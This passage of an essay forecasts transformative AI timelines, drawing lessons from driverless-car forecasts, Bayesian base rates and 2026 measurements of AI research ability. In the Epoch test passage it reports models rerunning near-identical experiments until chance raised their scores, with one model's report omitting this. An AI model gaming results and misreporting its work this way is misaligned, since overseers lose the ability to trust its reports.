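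The likelihood ratios matter far more. If the 2023 ratio had been 3 instead of 10, that year's forecast would have been 31 percent and the average score 0.30, worse than always saying 50 percent. Someone who found the 2016 test drives as convincing as the 2023 working service, and used a ratio of 10 both times, would have forecast 73 percent in 2016 and had an average score of 0.34. The good score depends on treating the earlier evidence as weak and the later evidence as strong. There were reasons to do that at the time, but they are much easier to accept in hindsight.

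Two cases would prove little even if someone had written the ratios down in advance. The combined method gave a probability of 0.65 × 0.60, or 39 percent, to what happened, which was no ten-city service by mid-2023 and then success by mid-2028. The base rate alone gave it 0.79 × 0.13, or 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is less than 4 in favour of the combined method, and choosing the inputs in hindsight weakens that evidence further. Davidson proposed a larger test of his approach, using the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, but did not carry it out.

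## Applying the method to transformative AI

The most direct argument from driverless cars to AI timelines treats driving as one small part of general intelligence. In 2019 Brooks reasoned that human-level AGI ought to be able to drive a car, so it can't arrive before a car that can drive anywhere. He took Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years as the wait for that car and concluded that AGI was at least that far away. The writer Martin Ford had asked 18 people in the field when AGI would arrive, and their average answer was 2099. Brooks was one of the 18 and had answered 2200. He thought the others were wildly optimistic, and later moved his own date to 2300.

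The logic is sound if AGI means AI that can do everything a person can do. AGI by 2040 then can't be more likely than software by 2040 that can drive anywhere. But someone whose forecasts conflict with this could revise either one. Someone with good evidence that AGI is ten years away should conclude that such driving software is at most ten years away too, perhaps because AI researchers will help to write it. Urmson's figure was also a weak starting point, since it was for the gradual replacement of human drivers, not for the software. And transformative AI doesn't have to include driving. AI that did most office and laboratory work could change the economy even if people still drove themselves.

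### An estimate below 1 percent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use driving as one part of a longer argument. The AI they have in mind must be able to do nearly all valuable work for at most $25 an hour and be in use on a large scale by 2043. They list ten things that must happen first, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the ten probabilities.

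| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
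| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Driving belongs to the first step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 forecasts of self-driving made since 1940, grade 27 as too optimistic and leave four open. They say self-driving took so long because roads present endless rare situations and because learning by trial and error there is slow and expensive. The game-playing program AlphaZero practised on 44 million games in nine hours, while a car company has to pay for fleets and years of driving. They add that many important jobs share both problems.

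These are good points, but the estimate hardly depends on them. If the first step were certain, the estimate would rise only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, and if the second were certain too, it would be 1.7 percent. Most of the pessimism comes from the cost of computing, robots, chip factories and political disruption.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Even 80 percent for every step would give only 11 percent. They say they have avoided the usual mistake of forgetting that success at one step makes the next more likely, but it is hard to account for this well. If the first three steps succeeded, companies would have cheap artificial engineers to help design robots and power stations, so the estimates of 60 and 46 percent for those steps might be too low.

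Some of their evidence about driverless cars has also turned out to be weak. They took Waymo's $30 billion valuation as a sign that well-informed investors were losing confidence, but investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. Allyn-Feuer counts his 2016 forecast that Level 4 cars would not be commercial, or close to it, by 2021 as a success, although Waymo had opened its service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020.

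### From a demonstration to a product

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team behind Tesla's driving software, drew a more general lesson in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described the work that follows a good demonstration as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example, takes about as much work as going from 90 to 99 percent.

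If he is right, the delay depends on how reliable the product has to be. Suppose each nine takes two years (an invented figure) and a demonstration fails one time in ten. A product that may fail one time in a hundred is then two years away, and one that may fail only one time in a million is ten years away. A taxi needs many more nines than a first draft that an editor will check. The record of driverless cars is therefore strong evidence of delay for AI that works unsupervised where mistakes are dangerous, but weaker evidence for AI whose work somebody checks.

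The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a product works. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects will take decades to unfold because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly, even if the methods improve quickly. They expect the slowest change where mistakes could cause serious harm. Robotaxis spread from one metropolitan area to ten in a little over five years, which fits this view fairly well.

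### Christiano's replies

When Christiano conceded his ten-city bets in 2023, he argued that driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering, or harder, because evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly. He therefore rejected the idea that AI should solve driving long before it can do engineering or science. Events since then have supported him. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, seven months before Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area.

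He also doubted that reliability would hold back most work as much as it held back cars. Most minutes of driving are easy, but a car has to avoid mistakes in the rare difficult ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and rethink their code before anyone uses it. He did accept the general lesson that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much bigger than it looks from test scores, and he expected this to be true throughout machine learning.

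Christiano said his lost bets had made him trust sceptical starting points only a little more. A rough calculation shows why one miss should have a limited effect. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that he was well calibrated or that he was far too optimistic about technology. If he was too optimistic, events he gave a 60 percent chance happened only 20 percent of the time. A miss on a 60 percent forecast then had a 40 percent chance if he was well calibrated and an 80 percent chance if he was too optimistic. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability that he was too optimistic from 50 to 67 percent.

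In July 2023 he gave a 30 percent chance that, by July 2033, AI systems would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. This is within the range he later thought he should have given robotaxis in 2016. But he noted that the people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had thought such a number was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent was too low. Their view is only modest evidence, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. He had also spent thousands of hours thinking about AI and only 10 to 20 on cars, but one reader replied that extra hours don't help someone whose model is wrong.

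Christiano's odds are about a hundred times those of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, even though his deadline is ten years earlier. Their stricter definition explains part of the gap. If the record of driverless-car forecasts changes the odds by a factor of about 2, it can't explain much of the rest.

### Comparing the two cases

Transformative AI would involve many kinds of work, and some are much more like driving than others.

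| Feature | Driverless taxis | Software and AI research | Physical or licensed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | Can kill a bystander | Usually small if tests catch it | Often high |
| Regulation | Permits before each launch | Little needs a permit | Licences, inspections and liability |
| Computing power | Must fit in the car | Can fill a data centre | Robots face some of the car's limits |
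| Checking results | Takes millions of miles | Quick for code, slow for research ideas | Often slow |
| Help from AI in developing it | Limited | Already substantial | Mostly indirect |

A reader of Christiano's essay roughly estimated how much computing power a car can carry. Tesla's driving computer used 36 watts, which would drain about 0.7 percent of the battery over ten hours of driving. A computer ten times as large would cut the car's range by about 6 percent and might add tens of thousands of dollars to its price, and one a hundred times as large would cripple the car. Companies training language models have been able to increase their computing power by that much. This difference is a reason to expect faster progress in AI than in driverless cars, at least for work that doesn't need a robot.

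Regulation may not stay as light as the table suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation would derail progress at 30 percent, because they expect governments to act once AI threatens jobs and national security. Within the industry, OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Driverless cars faced regulators from the start, whereas AI companies might face the strictest rules just as their systems become powerful enough to matter.

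The last row has no close counterpart in driving. A better robotaxi does little to help engineers design the next one, but an AI system that is better at research might help build its successor. If that feedback is strong, forecasts based on the past pace of progress will underestimate future progress.

### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

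The trend seems more trustworthy than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

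If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. If they doubled every seven months, that would happen in mid-2030. We can't infer from either date when AI could replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

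Forecasters can also overreact to a single measurement. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

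A bigger question is how far these results apply to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

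Results from inside the companies are also less impressive than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If models improved equally fast on both kinds of task, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer and extrapolations from METR's tests less accurate each year.

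OpenAI's agents have still improved quickly. In October they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. They needed more help on longer tasks. Kahn reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed. OpenAI also said that month that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

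Epoch AI ran a harder test of research ability, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a new way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published but that these models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation produced better scores, and Sol's report left this out. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method.

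This test used only one research problem, but models also fell short on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models did any of Epoch's own tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the marks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes such gaps partly to the fact that test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and companies train models for the tests.

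AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people were randomly assigned to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model was more useful, but only for one task with an easily measured result.

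METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data and interviews with its employees. It estimated that AI was advancing there at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI itself had caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would support a much weaker conclusion.

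Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's independence and unusual access make its estimate more credible than a company's announcement. But other researchers can't check the estimate the way IIHS checked Waymo's crash reports, so METR's record of judging such evidence matters more. That record is short, and METR stresses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

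### Current timeline models

Within days of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in response. The group was already moving towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI.

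In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about research | July to September 2027 |
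| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index of AI ability | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five methods agree closely, but most depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about its own work over the same period, so an error in that evidence would affect several at once. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their models might contain mistakes.

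Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability of under 4 percent to a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied. If the estimate is right, AI was progressing faster than the group thought. The surprise is also a reason to distrust the group's models, including the new ones, so it should widen the range of plausible dates as well as bring them forward.

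Their earlier record suggests a small correction in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, raised their estimate of measurable progress in July from 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. That is a slip factor of 1.3, which would turn a one-year forecast into one of about 16 months. This estimate comes from a single scenario and mostly from the kind of measurement on which AI does best, so the right correction could easily be larger.

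In response to the assessment, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) moved strongly towards expecting AI to fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to then accelerate by itself until it reached superintelligence. That acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to speed up research, and the research to produce better AI. The middle step could fail if researchers ran out of computing power for their experiments. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest version of this objection, but the shortage could still appear later.

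Other forecasts are much further apart, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost, on a large scale | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Christiano | July 2023 | AI has the impact of cheap simulated experts | 30% by July 2033 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
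| OpenAI | September 2026 | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first three forecasts came before nearly all the evidence from 2026, so a forecaster should not average them with the last two as if everyone had seen the same facts. The newest forecasts come from people who chose to work on AI because they expected it to matter soon. OpenAI's date is also a target.

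### A calculation for 2036

A forecaster can start with how long people have tried to build AGI, then add the direct evidence. Counting from 1956, researchers have gone 70 years without success. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 is 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent. The table shows how different likelihood ratios change this figure and the figures for the ends of Davidson's range.

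| First-trial probability | No direct evidence | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 22% | 48% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 45% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 64% | 86% |

If we had a 60 percent chance of seeing today's evidence in a world where AGI arrives by 2036, a likelihood ratio of 10 means we had a 6 percent chance of seeing it in a world where AGI doesn't arrive by then. A ratio of 30 lowers that chance to 2 percent, and a ratio of 100 lowers it to 0.6 percent.

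Some large ratio is reasonable, though it may look overconfident, because the starting point gives an 88 percent chance that AGI will arrive after 2076 or never. If AGI were that far away, few people would have expected AI to complete day-long programming tasks and do a growing share of AI companies' research by 2026. However, ruling out a very distant date is much easier than telling whether AGI will arrive in 2035 or 2050.

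To see how much this matters, suppose today's evidence had a 60 percent chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2036, 30 percent if it arrives between 2036 and 2076, and 2 percent otherwise. (These probabilities are invented.) The prior probabilities of the three outcomes are 2.6, 9.3 and 88.1 percent. The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2036 is then about 13, and Bayes' rule gives:

| AGI arrives | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
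|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 26% |
| Between 2036 and 2076 | 9.3% | 45% |
| Later or never | 88.1% | 29% |

Even if the evidence ruled out a date after 2076, the ratio would rise only to 21. A ratio of 30 would also require the evidence to be about three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives in the following four decades, and a ratio of 100 would require it to be nearly ten times as likely.

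A ratio of 10 therefore requires little more than believing that AI's abilities are real and would be surprising if AGI were a century away, and it doesn't require trusting any company's data. A ratio of 30 requires evidence that the remaining steps are short, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic or the doubling of OpenAI's success rate on research tasks in seven months. A ratio of 100 would be reasonable for someone who had seen AI run good research projects from start to finish, or who could confirm that the acceleration was real and nothing was about to slow it. Epoch's tests count against going that high, because AI might also excel at checkable tasks and struggle with original research if AGI were still 20 years away.

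The driving calculation used a ratio of 2 for test drives in 2016 and 10 for a working public service in 2023. AI now has working services with many users, so it is well past the stage of test drives. But they mostly help people do parts of their jobs, whereas a robotaxi does the driver's whole job within its area. Treating an AI assistant as proof that a full replacement is close would repeat the mistake of treating a good test drive as proof that a taxi service is close.

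### Why calendar years understate recent effort

The starting figure of 2.6 percent is based on weighting 1956, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same as 2026. If we count research effort as Davidson does, with his growth rate of 11 percent a year throughout, the estimated chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 rises to about 5 percent. If total effort instead grew by 30 percent a year over the next decade, the estimate would be about 12 percent, before taking any direct evidence into account.

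| How to count effort | No direct evidence | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2.6% | 21% | 45% | 73% |
| Research effort, growing 11% a year | 5% | 34% | 61% | 84% |
| Research effort, growing 30% a year from 2026 | 12% | 57% | 80% | 93% |

Growth of 30 percent could come from hiring or from AI doing research. If it comes from AI, a forecaster can easily count the same fact twice. If METR's estimate of faster progress is the reason for expecting 30 percent growth, it shouldn't also be a reason for choosing a ratio of 30 over 10. The table's bottom right corner is therefore hard to defend, because the evidence that would justify a ratio of 100 is largely evidence that AI is adding to research effort.

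### Capability and wide use

All these probabilities are for when AGI exists, because Davidson's first-trial probability is for building software that can do the work. Transformative AI, in the sense of a changed economy, also requires people to use AGI widely. If reaching wide use took five years, AGI would have to exist by 2031 for the economy to change by 2036. With the same likelihood ratios and calendar-year starting point, the probabilities fall from 21, 45 and 73 percent to 12, 29 and 58 percent.

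The five-year figure is only an illustration. Waymo took 5.4 years to expand from its public opening near Phoenix to ten metropolitan areas, and even then robotaxis provided a tiny share of the country's rides. Much AI work needs no new vehicles or depots, so it could spread faster. AGI might also help companies reorganise around it. Factories, hospitals and courts would probably take longer, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give.

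The effects could also begin before AGI exists. Another reader of Christiano's essay expected AI to spread as an increasingly capable assistant long before it could replace whole jobs, because solving the main problem in a field usually exposes many smaller ones. The economy could then change gradually, without a single year in which transformative AI arrived.

Which date matters depends on the decision. A government planning for lost jobs needs to know when AI will be cheap and widespread, but one worried about catastrophic misuse needs to know the earlier date when AI could first enable it. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, someone who wanted AI to design a deadly virus would need it to succeed only once, so its cost and how widely other people used it would hardly matter.
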